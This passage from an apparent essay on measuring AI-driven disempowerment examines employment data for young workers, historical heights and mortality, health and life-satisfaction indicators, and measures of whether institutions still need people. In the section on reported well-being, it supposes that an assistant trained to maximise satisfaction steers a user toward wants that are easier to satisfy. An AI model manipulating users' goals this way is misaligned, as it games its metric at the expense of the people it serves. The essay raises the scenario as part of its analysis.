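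The records also show that the gap opened because firms have been hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs have not been leaving faster, whether through layoffs or by choice. The distinction matters for measurement because a graduate whom nobody hires has no previous wage to lose and is missing from both layoff counts and payroll databases.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do, which Anthropic classifies by whether the AI does the task for the user or helps the user do it. Young workers' employment has fallen in jobs where AI mostly does tasks for people, while employment is flat or rising where it mostly helps. A typical increase in the first kind of use is associated with employment growth that is about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and less than 1 point lower for workers over 50.

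Base pay has barely responded. As in the imaginary town, average pay could be misleading, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with more senior, better-paid staff. The study therefore looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income in the most exposed professions, so these figures could miss part of the adjustment.

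### Other explanations for the gap

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, and one of those other differences may have discouraged employers from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups after controlling for each one. The table gives results for workers aged 22 to 25 in firms followed since 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth |
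|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. They were a plausible explanation because the Federal Reserve started raising them in March 2022. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it might miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against this explanation. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little.

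Education is the strongest alternative explanation for the gap. Controlling for it halves the gap, and after controlling for all three factors, what remains is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have become less willing to hire recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. However, language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, and if that is why firms are hiring fewer graduates, then controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI itself. The data cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures as the ends of a range. One of their checks suggests that education does not explain the whole gap. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

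The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 because people could do them from home, but they began to decline in the middle of that year, well before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss had reversed the earlier gain by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and a return to normal would not explain them.

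The result may also not hold outside ADP's clients, which are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, small enough to be chance. The two sources give close results for professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap above 20 points, but their results differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference, but young people may also have found exposed jobs in new and smaller firms that the payroll sample leaves out.

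In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare those months with the same months in the previous four years, and to compare recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but they still found no significant rise.

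Both results could be right. A graduate who hoped to write software for $80,000 but serves coffee for $30,000 is employed, so she does not raise the unemployment rate, though her career and income have suffered. Fairlie and Wu also exclude students, so their figures omit people who return to university because they cannot find work. Measuring how much young people have lost would require data on the earnings of all of them, including students and people without jobs.

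In their summary of results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) decline to treat any single study as definitive. A monitor could reasonably report that large American employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs exposed to AI, and that AI is a plausible cause. Applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

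### What to publish

A statistics office should start with average earnings per adult, counting people without jobs as zero. Since this figure also falls when more people retire or study, the office should publish it by age group, and the average for ages 25 to 54 could be the headline figure. Alongside it, the office should publish the median and the earnings of the lowest-paid tenth and quarter, calculated on the same basis. It can also include figures for people in work, but only together with these measures.

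Following the same people from year to year would show what happens to those who lose their jobs. Tax records suit this better than payroll companies' data, because payroll companies lose track of anyone who moves to a firm that is not a client, and the Stanford researchers kept the same set of firms, not the same set of people. But following the same people can miss falling pay among new workers. Most workers' pay rises as they gain experience, so a panel of people who already had jobs in 2022 could show healthy gains in a decade when each new class of graduates earned less than the one before. The office should therefore also compare earnings at the same age, for example those of all 25-year-olds in 2022 and in 2026.

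Any of these figures can be broken down by how exposed people's work is to AI. The office would have to classify people without a job by their last occupation, or by their field of study if they have never worked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* already tracks employment by age and AI exposure at ADP's client companies. An official version could add people missing from payrolls.

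Earnings should also be reported alongside hours. If a worker's yearly pay falls by 20% while her hours fall by 30%, she earns 14% more per hour. She may have chosen a shorter week, or her employer may have cut her shifts. Researchers can survey people about whether they want more hours, much as Fairlie and Wu's wider measure counts those who want a job but are not actively looking for one. Historians have no such answers for the labourers whose working year grew to 300 days, so they still disagree about whether those labourers chose to work more.

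Earnings leave out income from property and from the state, which could become most of what people live on if AI replaces a lot of work. *Distributional national accounts* would include both. They divide all national income, including profits that companies keep and health insurance that employers pay for, among all adults, so that the parts add up to the official total. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman built such accounts for the United States and found that average income per adult grew by about 60% between 1980 and 2014, while the income of the poorer half, before taxes and benefits, did not grow.

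The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter dispute that result. They also worked from tax records but found a much smaller rise in inequality, largely because they made different assumptions about who receives income that doesn't appear on tax returns. An office that publishes such accounts should show how much the results change under each set of assumptions.

These accounts are useful for detecting disempowerment mainly because they can show each group's income by source. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives $30,000 per adult, of which $25,000 is pay. Ten years later it receives $36,000, of which $9,000 is pay and $26,000 is a payment from the government. Real income has risen by 20%, which is a gain in living standards. But most of that income now depends on what the government decides each year instead of on employers who need the work done, and the total alone would not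 show this change.

### Workers in other countries

National figures cover only people within a country's borders, but a technology may harm people outside them. Wage series for England or for Great Britain omit Irish workers, although Ireland was part of the same state from 1801, so they do not reflect the famine that killed about a million people there in the 1840s. They also omit Indian spinners and weavers, who lost markets to British machines and, as Humphries notes, were largely shut out of Britain's home and colonial markets for cotton.

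AI services cross borders even more easily than cloth. Suppose an American bank spends $5 million a year on a call centre in Manila, nearly all of it to pay 1,000 workers. The bank replaces them with an AI system from an American supplier for $1 million a year. The bank's profits rise by $4 million and the supplier's income by $1 million, so American GDP rises by $5 million and no American loses a job. The Philippines loses $5 million of GDP, nearly all of it wages. A monitoring office in Washington would see only the gain, however carefully it counted unemployed Americans.

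Philippine statistics would record the loss, but a country that depends on selling office work abroad may lack monthly payroll data or the staff to analyse them. International bodies could help the countries that rely most on exporting services to collect data on employment and pay in those industries, by age. These bodies could also publish a global income distribution that counts each adult once, so that the thousand people in Manila would together count a thousand times as much as any one of the bank's shareholders.

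## Using height, health and reported well-being

Even a complete record of incomes leaves out much of how people live. A labourer who moved to Manchester in 1840 for better pay might have drunk worse water and lost more of his children, and no wage series would record either. When historians could not agree on wages and prices, some turned to evidence that depended on neither, such as the height of army recruits and the death rates of towns.

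### What adult height records

Genes explain most of the difference in height between two individuals, but differences between the averages of large groups mostly reflect conditions during childhood. Children can grow only on the food left over after staying warm, fighting infections and working, so average height reflects this remainder, called net nutrition.

*Height and health in late eighteenth-century England* (Jaadla, Shaw-Taylor and Davenport, 2020) describes how diet, sanitation and labour affect height. The quality of food matters as well as the quantity, since protein and milk promote growth. Constant exposure to sewage can damage a child's gut, so the child absorbs less of each meal, and long hours of hard labour make a child need more food. Growing up in a filthy town could therefore leave a well-fed boy as short as a badly fed boy from a clean village.

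This makes height a useful check on wages, because it reflects the dirt and overwork that a wage series leaves out, and it needs no price index. It also covers people whose families had no regular wage. But a fall in height can't show whether food, disease or work caused it. Height can also miss hardship that ended early, because badly fed children who later eat better may catch up, sometimes growing until their mid-twenties.

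### British soldiers and convicts

Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military and charity records in *Height, Health, and History* (1990) to bring height into the standard-of-living debate on a large scale. They found that the average height of British men generally rose from the mid-eighteenth century until about the generation born in the 1820s, then fell until the mid-nineteenth century.

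Komlos, in *The Secular Trend in the Biological Standard of Living*, corrected what he considered statistical mistakes in earlier work on soldiers and found a substantial fall in height in the late eighteenth century. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists?*, also revised the earlier estimates and found an even longer decline. Nicholas and Steckel (1991), in *Heights and Living Standards of English Workers*, found that height also fell after 1780 among English convicts shipped to Australia, and that boys had their growth spurt later, another sign of poor nutrition.

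| Study | People measured | Born in the late eighteenth century | Born in the early nineteenth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Height, Health, and History* | Mainly soldiers | Taller | Taller until about the 1820s, then shorter |
| Komlos | Soldiers | Much shorter | |
| Nicholas and Steckel | Convicts | Shorter after 1780 | Series ends in 1815 |
| Cinnirella | Soldiers | Shorter | Partial recovery from 1805 to 1814, then shorter |

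The main disagreement is therefore about the late eighteenth century, and it arises even among historians who studied soldiers. One reason is that armies turned away short men, and the minimum height changed with the need for recruits. The British Army lowered its minimum from 65 inches to 63 in 1883, according to *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* (Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz, 2017). Suppose all men averaged 66 inches, with a standard deviation of 2.6 inches. Recruits would average about 67.5 inches under the higher minimum and 66.6 under the lower one, a fall of almost an inch with no change in the population. Historians have to estimate how many short men are missing from the records, and different methods can produce different trends.

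The convict evidence is also disputed. One analysis found that English convicts born around 1815 were shorter than those born 15 to 20 years earlier, and that the fall was greatest among rural women. Jackson (1996) argued in *The heights of rural-born English female convicts transported to New South Wales* that these findings were wrong.

Cinnirella suggests that two changes in the countryside could partly explain the decline. Parliament allowed landowners to enclose common land, and the cottage industry that Engels had idealised was disappearing. His results for London suggest that conditions in towns may also have contributed. Jaadla and colleagues report that he found London recruits born before 1800 were no shorter than rural recruits, while those born later were 2.4 cm shorter.

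Height data add most to the wage evidence after about 1820. By then Feinstein's real-wage index was rising slowly and Lindert and Williamson's was rising fast, but soldiers born over the next few decades were shorter than those born earlier. If the soldiers were representative of the population, workers could buy more while their children grew up in worse health.

### When better jobs make soldiers shorter

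Height records may not represent the population, because most of the men in them either volunteered for the army or committed a crime. Tall men tend to earn more, partly because a healthy childhood makes people both taller and more productive. Bodenhorn and colleagues argue that when civilian jobs improve, tall men have more reason to stay out of the army, so recruits become shorter even if nobody's health has changed.

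Suppose half the young men in a town are 172 cm tall and half are 166 cm, so the average is 169 cm. In a bad year, ten men from each group enlist, and the recruits also average 169 cm. Then a factory opens and offers good wages to strong men. Only four of the taller men now enlist, along with ten of the shorter ones, and the recruits' average falls to 167.7 cm. If better food had meanwhile made every man in town half a centimetre taller, the recruits would still average only 168.2 cm:

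measured change = change in the population + change in who enlists

−0.8 cm = +0.5 cm − 1.3 cm

A historian who has only the recruits' heights sees a loss of 0.8 cm and cannot separate the two parts. Adjusting for occupation does not solve the problem. If labourers are overrepresented among the recruits, the historian can give them less weight, but the labourers who enlisted may have been shorter than those who found better work.

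Conscription provides a check on the argument, because countries that used it usually measured nearly every young man. Bodenhorn and colleagues gathered 169 samples from 101 studies and looked for any decade in which average height fell by at least 1 cm. They found such a decade in 20% of the conscript samples, more than half of the volunteer samples and 70% of the prisoner samples. Conscript armies were common on the European continent and rare in Britain and America, so differences between countries could explain some of the gap. But the gap between volunteers and conscripts remained when they controlled for broad region and period.

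In France, students at the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school, became sharply shorter in the 1820s and 1830s, while conscripts slowly grew taller throughout the century. Irish heights also call for caution. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Irish recruits were taller than English ones, although Ireland was poorer, and concluded that Irishmen had fewer alternatives to enlisting. Nicholas and Steckel support their own pessimistic conclusion by noting that English convicts became shorter relative to Irish ones. But this could also have happened if tall Englishmen's prospects improved and kept more of them out of crime.

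Bodenhorn and colleagues also devised a test for whether the kind of man who enlists has been changing. If it has not, fully grown men born in the same year should have the same average height whether they enlisted at 24 or at 27. Both British Army samples they examined failed every version of this test. In a later reply, *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* (2019), Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz stressed that the test can detect the problem but cannot correct it, so the failure does not prove that British heights held steady or rose.

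### The case that people really did shrink

Komlos responded in *Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* (2018) that many independent samples, of women as well as men, show the same decline in height. He argues that it would be an "unfathomable coincidence" if self-selection had biased them all in the same way. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a growing economy could bias several samples in the same direction by improving the alternatives to both enlisting and stealing.

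*Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019) offers stronger evidence from the Union Army in the American Civil War. It compares men who enlisted within the same 90 days, so wages and the public mood had little time to change. In each of three such periods, the youngest generation was between 0.4 and 0.8 inches shorter than men born in 1831. This comparison probably understates the decline, because the army drew its older recruits from further down the social scale. At 23, soldiers had about 60% of the wealth of civilians of the same age, and at 30 only 45%.

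Changes in army pay also count against the sceptics' explanation. Between the early and late years of the war, a soldier's total pay rose from 64% to 103% of civilian pay in cities and from 108% to 174% in the countryside. Better pay should have attracted taller men, but recruits became shorter. Komlos and A'Hearn think that patriotism brought in many prosperous volunteers at first and then faded. They also cite estimates that American output of calories fell by 11% and output of protein by 18% between 1840 and 1850. These estimates are valuable because they do not depend on who joined the army.

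Zimran (2019), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, linked soldiers to census records and corrected for selection with a statistical model. He still found that height fell by a net 0.64 inches between the generations born in 1832 and 1860, although the correction changed the path of the decline. The American decline therefore looks real. The British decline is less certain because the 90-day comparisons, the pay figures and Zimran's correction all concern the United States.

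Soldiers seem to have been of typical height in at least one British generation. In 1798 and 1799, officials in Dorset listed men for a militia ballot and recorded their heights whether or not they later served. Jaadla and colleagues used these lists to study 6,753 men aged 18 to 45, whose average height was 168.7 cm. This is very close to the estimate in *Height, Health, and History* for soldiers born in the same years. But Dorset was a farming county with no large town, and lists from a single point in time cannot confirm a trend.

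The Dorset lists also show that gentlemen and farmers were only 2 to 3 cm taller than labourers, servants and weavers. Historians often cite a gap of 10 to 22 cm between teenage cadets at Sandhurst, the officers' academy, and destitute London boys sent to sea by the Marine Society, a charity, but that comparison exaggerates inequality. In Dorset, large differences in wealth went with small differences in height, so a modest fall in average height could accompany a large fall in living standards.

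If AI took over many office jobs, changes in who gets measured could make the population look healthier than it was. Fit young people who would have become accountants might join the army, and its medical records would then show recruits becoming taller and stronger even while young people in general were becoming worse off. Records from gyms and fitness watches have a similar weakness, because they cover only people who choose to use them and can afford to. A monitor should instead measure a random sample, or everyone in an age group, and keep trying to reach the people who do not turn up.

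### Death rates in the growing towns

Death registers cover people who are missing from army height records. Szreter and Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's largest provincial towns averaged only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They believe conditions worsened as industrial towns grew quickly, and Szreter blames local politics, including ratepayers who would not pay for better infrastructure. In their account, sustained improvement began only in the 1870s, after towns began to take public health seriously.

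Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, disputes that there was a sudden crisis. She calculated an average life expectancy of 33 years for seven large towns in 1838–44, and it was still 33 in the 1850s and 1860s. Her estimates differ from Szreter and Mooney's partly because they drew town boundaries differently. For Manchester, Szreter and Mooney used a figure of 25.3 years that covered only the most urban parts of the registration district. Davenport included the whole district, as the later figures do, and got 28. For Liverpool, Szreter and Mooney relied on deaths in a single year, while Davenport averaged seven years.

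The supposed fall from the 1820s to the 1830s is even less secure because, as Davenport points out, it depends entirely on records from Glasgow. She agrees that more young children died from the 1830s onwards, but she finds the same rise in the countryside. Around the Devon village of Morchard Bishop, the number of one-year-olds per thousand who died before their fifth birthday rose from 48 in 1825–37 to 86 in 1838–44, although the later figure covers a wider area. Davenport suspects that scarlet fever had become more dangerous on its own, in which case some of the extra deaths were not caused by factories or negligent town councils.

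Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, answered that scarlet fever came too late to explain the change. They argued that it had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s. Davenport replied in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021) that she still found no dramatic drop using their method, and presented new evidence that scarlet fever was already killing many children by the late 1830s.

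The case for a sudden collapse confined to industrial towns now looks weak. But large towns were deadly, and life expectancy in England and Wales hardly improved between the 1820s and the 1870s, while output per worker grew strongly. Anyone monitoring for disempowerment would want to notice growth that continues for so long without lengthening lives.

Part of that stagnation came from people moving to towns. Suppose life expectancy is 45 years in the countryside and 33 in towns, and 30% of people live in towns. The weighted average is 41.4 years. If both places then gain a year but half the population now lives in towns, the average falls to 40 because more people live in the less healthy place. A monitor would need to publish both the national and local figures, since the national figure alone would show only a decline and the local figures alone would miss the harm to people who moved.

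### Health indicators today

Rich countries now register almost every death, so researchers no longer have to infer childhood conditions from soldiers' heights. The United States is a useful test case because health and GDP have diverged there before.

| Indicator | American figures | Time before a change shows up | Who or what it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 78.8 years in 2019, 76.4 in 2021, 79.0 in 2024 | Final figures take about a year | Illness that does not kill, and losses in small groups |
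| Infant mortality | 5.4 deaths per 1,000 births in 2021, 5.6 in 2022 and 2023, about 5.5 in 2024 | Months for the effect, about a year for final figures | Households without babies |
| Midlife mortality | Drug overdoses at all ages killed about 105,000 people in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024 | Often years, because harm builds up slowly | Young graduates who cannot start a career |
| Child growth | About one child in five is obese | About five years at school entry, twenty for adult height | Harm that begins after childhood |
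| Mental health | 40% of high-school students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2023, up from 30% in 2013 | Weeks for the effect, up to two years for this survey | Teenagers who have left school |

**Life expectancy** is the number of years a newborn would live if the death rates of a single year applied throughout her life, so it is not a forecast. The fall of 2.4 years between 2019 and 2021 reflects deaths during the pandemic and is a poor guide to how long babies born in 2021 will live. Sudden falls like this usually come from epidemics. Steckel traces American life expectancy from 38.3 years in 1850 to 76.7 in 1998 and notes that it has generally been much less volatile than GDP. A small decline that lasts for several years without an epidemic therefore deserves attention.

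**Infant mortality** responds quickly to a mother's health, her income and the care she can get. But so few infants die in rich countries that the rate for one city or occupation can jump by chance. A rise may also reflect more premature births, or a change in how doctors record babies who die within minutes of birth.

**Midlife mortality** is the clearest recent example of health worsening during economic growth. Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 rose between 1999 and 2013, while real GDP grew by roughly 30%. Drugs, alcohol and suicide accounted for much of the increase. Andrew Gelman pointed out that the average person in this age band was older in 2013 than in 1999, because the baby boomers were moving through it. Correcting for this removes a good part of the rise, but the contrast with other rich countries, where midlife death rates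 fell substantially, remains.

Job loss can shorten lives too. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the layoffs and still 10–15% higher two decades later. Such an effect would barely show in national figures. If 5% of people in their late forties lost their jobs and their death rate rose by 15%, the rate for the whole age group would rise by only 0.75%. To see the harm, a statistics office would have to link death records to people's earlier occupations and employers.

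**Child growth** could give an earlier warning than adult height. A child born in 2026 will reach adult height in the 2040s, but a school nurse can measure her in 2031. England already weighs and measures most children in state schools at ages four to five and ten to eleven. Height alone would miss a common form of poor diet in rich countries, where cheap food can give a child enough calories to grow tall but also make her obese. A monitor should therefore track weight as well, separately for poor and rich neighbourhoods.

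**Mental health** might respond before the other measures, since someone who expects to lose her career may become anxious while she is still employed and physically well. But its figures are the hardest to compare over time. Diagnoses rise when doctors screen more patients, and people may describe the same feelings differently as the stigma fades. Suicide records depend less on how people describe their feelings, but they capture only the most extreme cases, and coroners differ in how they classify uncertain deaths. The choice of starting year also matters, as it does for rents, because much of the increase in sadness among American teenagers came before ChatGPT's release.

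### When medicine improves and influence falls

Jaadla and colleagues note that medicine in the eighteenth century was so poor that rich people gained little from buying more of it. Death rates therefore reflected food, housing and infection fairly directly. Modern medicine can keep people alive in worse conditions, and AI could strengthen this effect.

Suppose AI finds cancers earlier and cancer deaths in middle age fall from 100 to 80 per 100,000 people. Over the same years, deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs rise from 50 to 65. Total deaths from these causes fall from 150 to 145, so life expectancy may well rise and conceal the increase in deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs. Publishing deaths by cause would show both changes, whereas a composite index of health could hide them.

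All the indicators could also improve together under relative disempowerment. If AI systems designed new drugs, monitored every pregnancy and detected depression early, infant deaths and suicides might fall even as the same systems took over decisions about which treatments the state would fund. The health indicators would correctly show a gain in welfare, but they wouldn't show that patients had lost their say in those decisions, because they measure people's health regardless of who chose the treatments.

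Bad health figures are likewise poor evidence of lost influence. A new virus could shorten lives in a country whose citizens remained in charge. Health still belongs in a set of indicators because it can reveal a loss of welfare, including absolute disempowerment, that income figures miss.

### Asking people how their lives are going

Surveys of life satisfaction seem to offer a shortcut, since people can weigh their own income, health, work and freedom. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 to 10. Gallup, a polling company, asks people around the world to place themselves on an imaginary ladder, with the worst possible life for them at the bottom and the best at the top.

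The answers do track people's circumstances. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which averages three years of Gallup's results, Finland scored 7.7, the United States 6.7 and Afghanistan 1.4. Within countries, richer and healthier people tend to give higher answers, and unemployed people lower ones. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that, on average, people who lost their jobs did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after they found new work. If AI took people's jobs, a payment that replaced their lost wages might therefore not replace whatever else the jobs had provided.

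But people do get used to many other changes. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours. The sample was tiny, and later research on larger prizes has found lasting gains in satisfaction. Still, how satisfied people say they are depends on what they compare their lives with, and that comparison can change as their lives do.

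Philosophers call a desire *adaptive* when someone has adjusted it to what she can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they probably complained less because they had learned to expect little.

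The same thing could happen to people who slowly lose control over their work and government. A woman who remembers choosing her own career may resent having an AI system assign her tasks, while her daughter, who has never known anything else, may rate her life 8 out of 10. If the national average stayed at 7 for thirty years, we couldn't tell from the average alone whether people never valued the control they lost or each generation learned to expect less.

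People sometimes report being content because they have adapted to losing control over decisions, but people also hand over decisions willingly, as when a patient lets an AI system choose her treatment. Before calling such a preference adaptive, a researcher would want to know whether the patient had a real alternative and understood it, and whether she would make the same choice if she could go back.

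The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over their lives. If those answers fell while life satisfaction held steady, that would be a reason to check whether people had adapted to having less control. But the answers might not fall even if people lost control, because people can feel in control when they aren't, and they can get used to having less of it. Comparing generations would help only a little, since the young and the old differ in many other ways.

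AI systems create a further problem if they shape what people want. Suppose an assistant recommends a woman's hobbies, friends and goals for ten years, and its developer trains it to maximise users' reported satisfaction. It could raise her score by helping her achieve what she already wanted, or by steering her towards wants that are easier to satisfy. In the second case, her answer may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that the system serves her, because the system helped set the standard she judges it by.

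An experiment could provide better evidence. Before the 2018 US elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users reported slightly higher well-being than the control group and went on using Facebook less after the payments ended. Many evidently preferred to use it less once they had tried going without it. Researchers could similarly pay a randomly chosen group of people to do without an AI assistant for several months, then ask how satisfied they were, which goals they still cared about and how much of the assistant's help they wanted back.

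## Measuring whether institutions still need people

People can be healthy, prosperous and satisfied in a country whose government would lose nothing by ignoring them. They would lack *leverage*, the ability to make an institution worse off by withholding something it needs. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, taxpayers can evade or emigrate, and soldiers can refuse orders. Firms and governments make concessions partly to prevent these actions.

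An institution can need people who have little leverage over it. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people's work and used violence to stop them from withholding it. The indicators below measure need, so a high value shows only that people have something to bargain with. A falling value is more informative, because people gain little by refusing to cooperate with an institution that doesn't need them.

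### Taxes on wages and spending

A government that lives on its people's wages and purchases loses money when they do badly. One indicator of this dependence is:

human tax share = taxes on wages and household spending ÷ all tax revenue

In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, the share was roughly 73% in 2023. The figure in the table is calculated from the average tax mix in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*.

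| Tax | Share of revenue | Part from wages or household spending | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | All | 25.5 points |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | About 70% | 16.5 points |
| Value added tax | 20.5% | All | 20.5 points |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8% | All | 10.8 points |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | None | 0 |
| Property and other taxes | 7.6% | None | 0 |

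In a new OECD (2025) breakdown of who pays income tax in 29 countries, taxes on employees' pay averaged 6.0% of GDP, about 70% of the 8.6% raised by all personal income tax. Between 2011 and 2023, employees' share of income tax fell in 19 of the countries, while the share from capital grew in most. But income tax from employees rose relative to GDP in 18 of the 29.

A single year's figure can be misleading. In the Netherlands, the share of income tax paid by employees fell from 64.2% to 56.0% between 2022 and 2023 because owners of closely held companies paid themselves profits before a tax reform.

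Taxes on spending have a more serious weakness, because people can pay them out of state benefits. If a government pays a jobless woman $20,000 a year and she spends $2,000 of it on sales tax, the human tax share includes that $2,000, although the government is only getting back its own money. If AI put millions of people in her position, the share could stay high while the government stopped depending on them. A monitor should therefore subtract the tax that people pay out of state benefits.

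A cruder measure for the United States is the share of federal revenue that comes from individual income and payroll taxes, which was 84% in fiscal 2025 according to the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). This share includes tax on capital gains, so a stock-market boom can raise it without making workers any more important. It was 85.3% in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, down from 86.8% a year earlier (CBO, 2026). Higher customs duties help explain the drop, but corporate taxes don't, because they fell by 24% over the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

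The AI boom has therefore not yet given the federal government a substitute for taxes on workers. That is partly a policy choice. In 2025 Congress let companies deduct the cost of new equipment from their taxable profits immediately, and a later Congress could reverse that. The tax share covers only a government's current sources of revenue, so a monitor would also want an estimate of how much the government could raise by taxing AI profits.

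In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe the order in which these revenues might disappear. Revenue from taxes on work would go first, because it shrinks with the labour share. Governments could then turn to consumption taxes, which also reach people who live on capital income. Those taxes would stop raising much revenue later, if autonomous AI systems used most of the economy's resources and left little human consumption to tax. Publishing revenue from wage and spending taxes separately would show how far a country had moved through this sequence.

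### Household spending and AI investment

Companies that sell to households have to make things people want. The usual indicator of this dependence is household consumption divided by GDP, which statisticians publish every quarter. In the United States it has been about 68% in recent years.

Household consumption's share of GDP can fall a long way while people consume more. If consumption grows by 2% a year and GDP by 5%, the share drops from 68% to about 51% in ten years, even though households buy 22% more. Households are no worse off if welfare is judged by the level of consumption, but businesses would have less reason to care what households want.

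AI investment is harder to measure because the national accounts have no category for it, so economists usually add up spending on computers, software and data centres. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure exaggerates AI's contribution because many of the chips were imported, and imports do not add to GDP. The category also includes computers unrelated to AI.

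Investment has since kept growing faster than consumption. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8%, software investment at 9.6%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Home building shrank by 3.3%. Rainey attributes this to data centres crowding out housing, while *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) puts more weight on mortgage rates, which had risen by over a percentage point in a year.

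Baker also notes that Americans' total inflation-adjusted wages had risen by only 0.6% in a year, too little to pay for such growth in spending. He thinks richer households were spending more because their stocks had gained value. The consumption share can therefore be high even in an economy that caters to a small group of owners, so anyone monitoring it should break it down by household income and by whether the money came from work.

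Household consumption can also fall as a share of GDP for reasons unrelated to AI. Chinese households have consumed a small share of GDP for decades, currently about 40%. American households consumed just under half of GDP in 1944, when the government was buying huge quantities of weapons and needed unusually large numbers of soldiers and factory workers.

### What a strike costs

A strike tests directly whether an employer needs its workers. What it costs the employer each day is:

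cost of a strike = income lost − wages saved

Suppose a parcel company earns $1 million a day before paying its workers $300,000. A strike that stops all deliveries costs the company $700,000 a day. If robots and AI systems can keep 80% of deliveries going, the company earns $800,000 and pays no wages, so it is $100,000 a day better off during the strike.

Published statistics do not come close to measuring whether institutions still need people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American work stoppages that involve at least 1,000 workers and the working days lost to them, but not the lost output. It recorded 31 stoppages in 2024, involving about 271,500 workers. A low number of strikes could mean that workers are content, that employers give in early, or that unions know they would lose.

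Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner used records from 1984 to 2004 to compare New York hospitals during nurses' strikes with other hospitals nearby. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital, although they were treated about as intensively as usual. A count of procedures would therefore have missed some of the hospitals' need for their nurses. If AI systems and robots took over nursing, repeating the study would show whether hospitals still needed human nurses in this way.

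Studies of how much strikes cost firms can miss a decline in workers' leverage because unions choose when to strike. If only the strongest unions still strike, the average strike may remain costly while most workers lose their bargaining power. Researchers could also track how much output firms lose when storms or flu outbreaks keep people from work, since unions don't choose when those happen.

### Who owns capital

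People can also have leverage as owners. A shareholder can vote or sell, and someone with enough savings can turn down a bad job. The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of household wealth show that in recent years the richest tenth of American households have held close to nine-tenths of all shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half about 1%.

A more useful indicator of disempowerment would be the number of adults who could live on the returns from their capital. If basic needs cost $15,000 a year and capital earns 4% after inflation, a person needs $375,000. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, much of it in a home it could not sell without moving.

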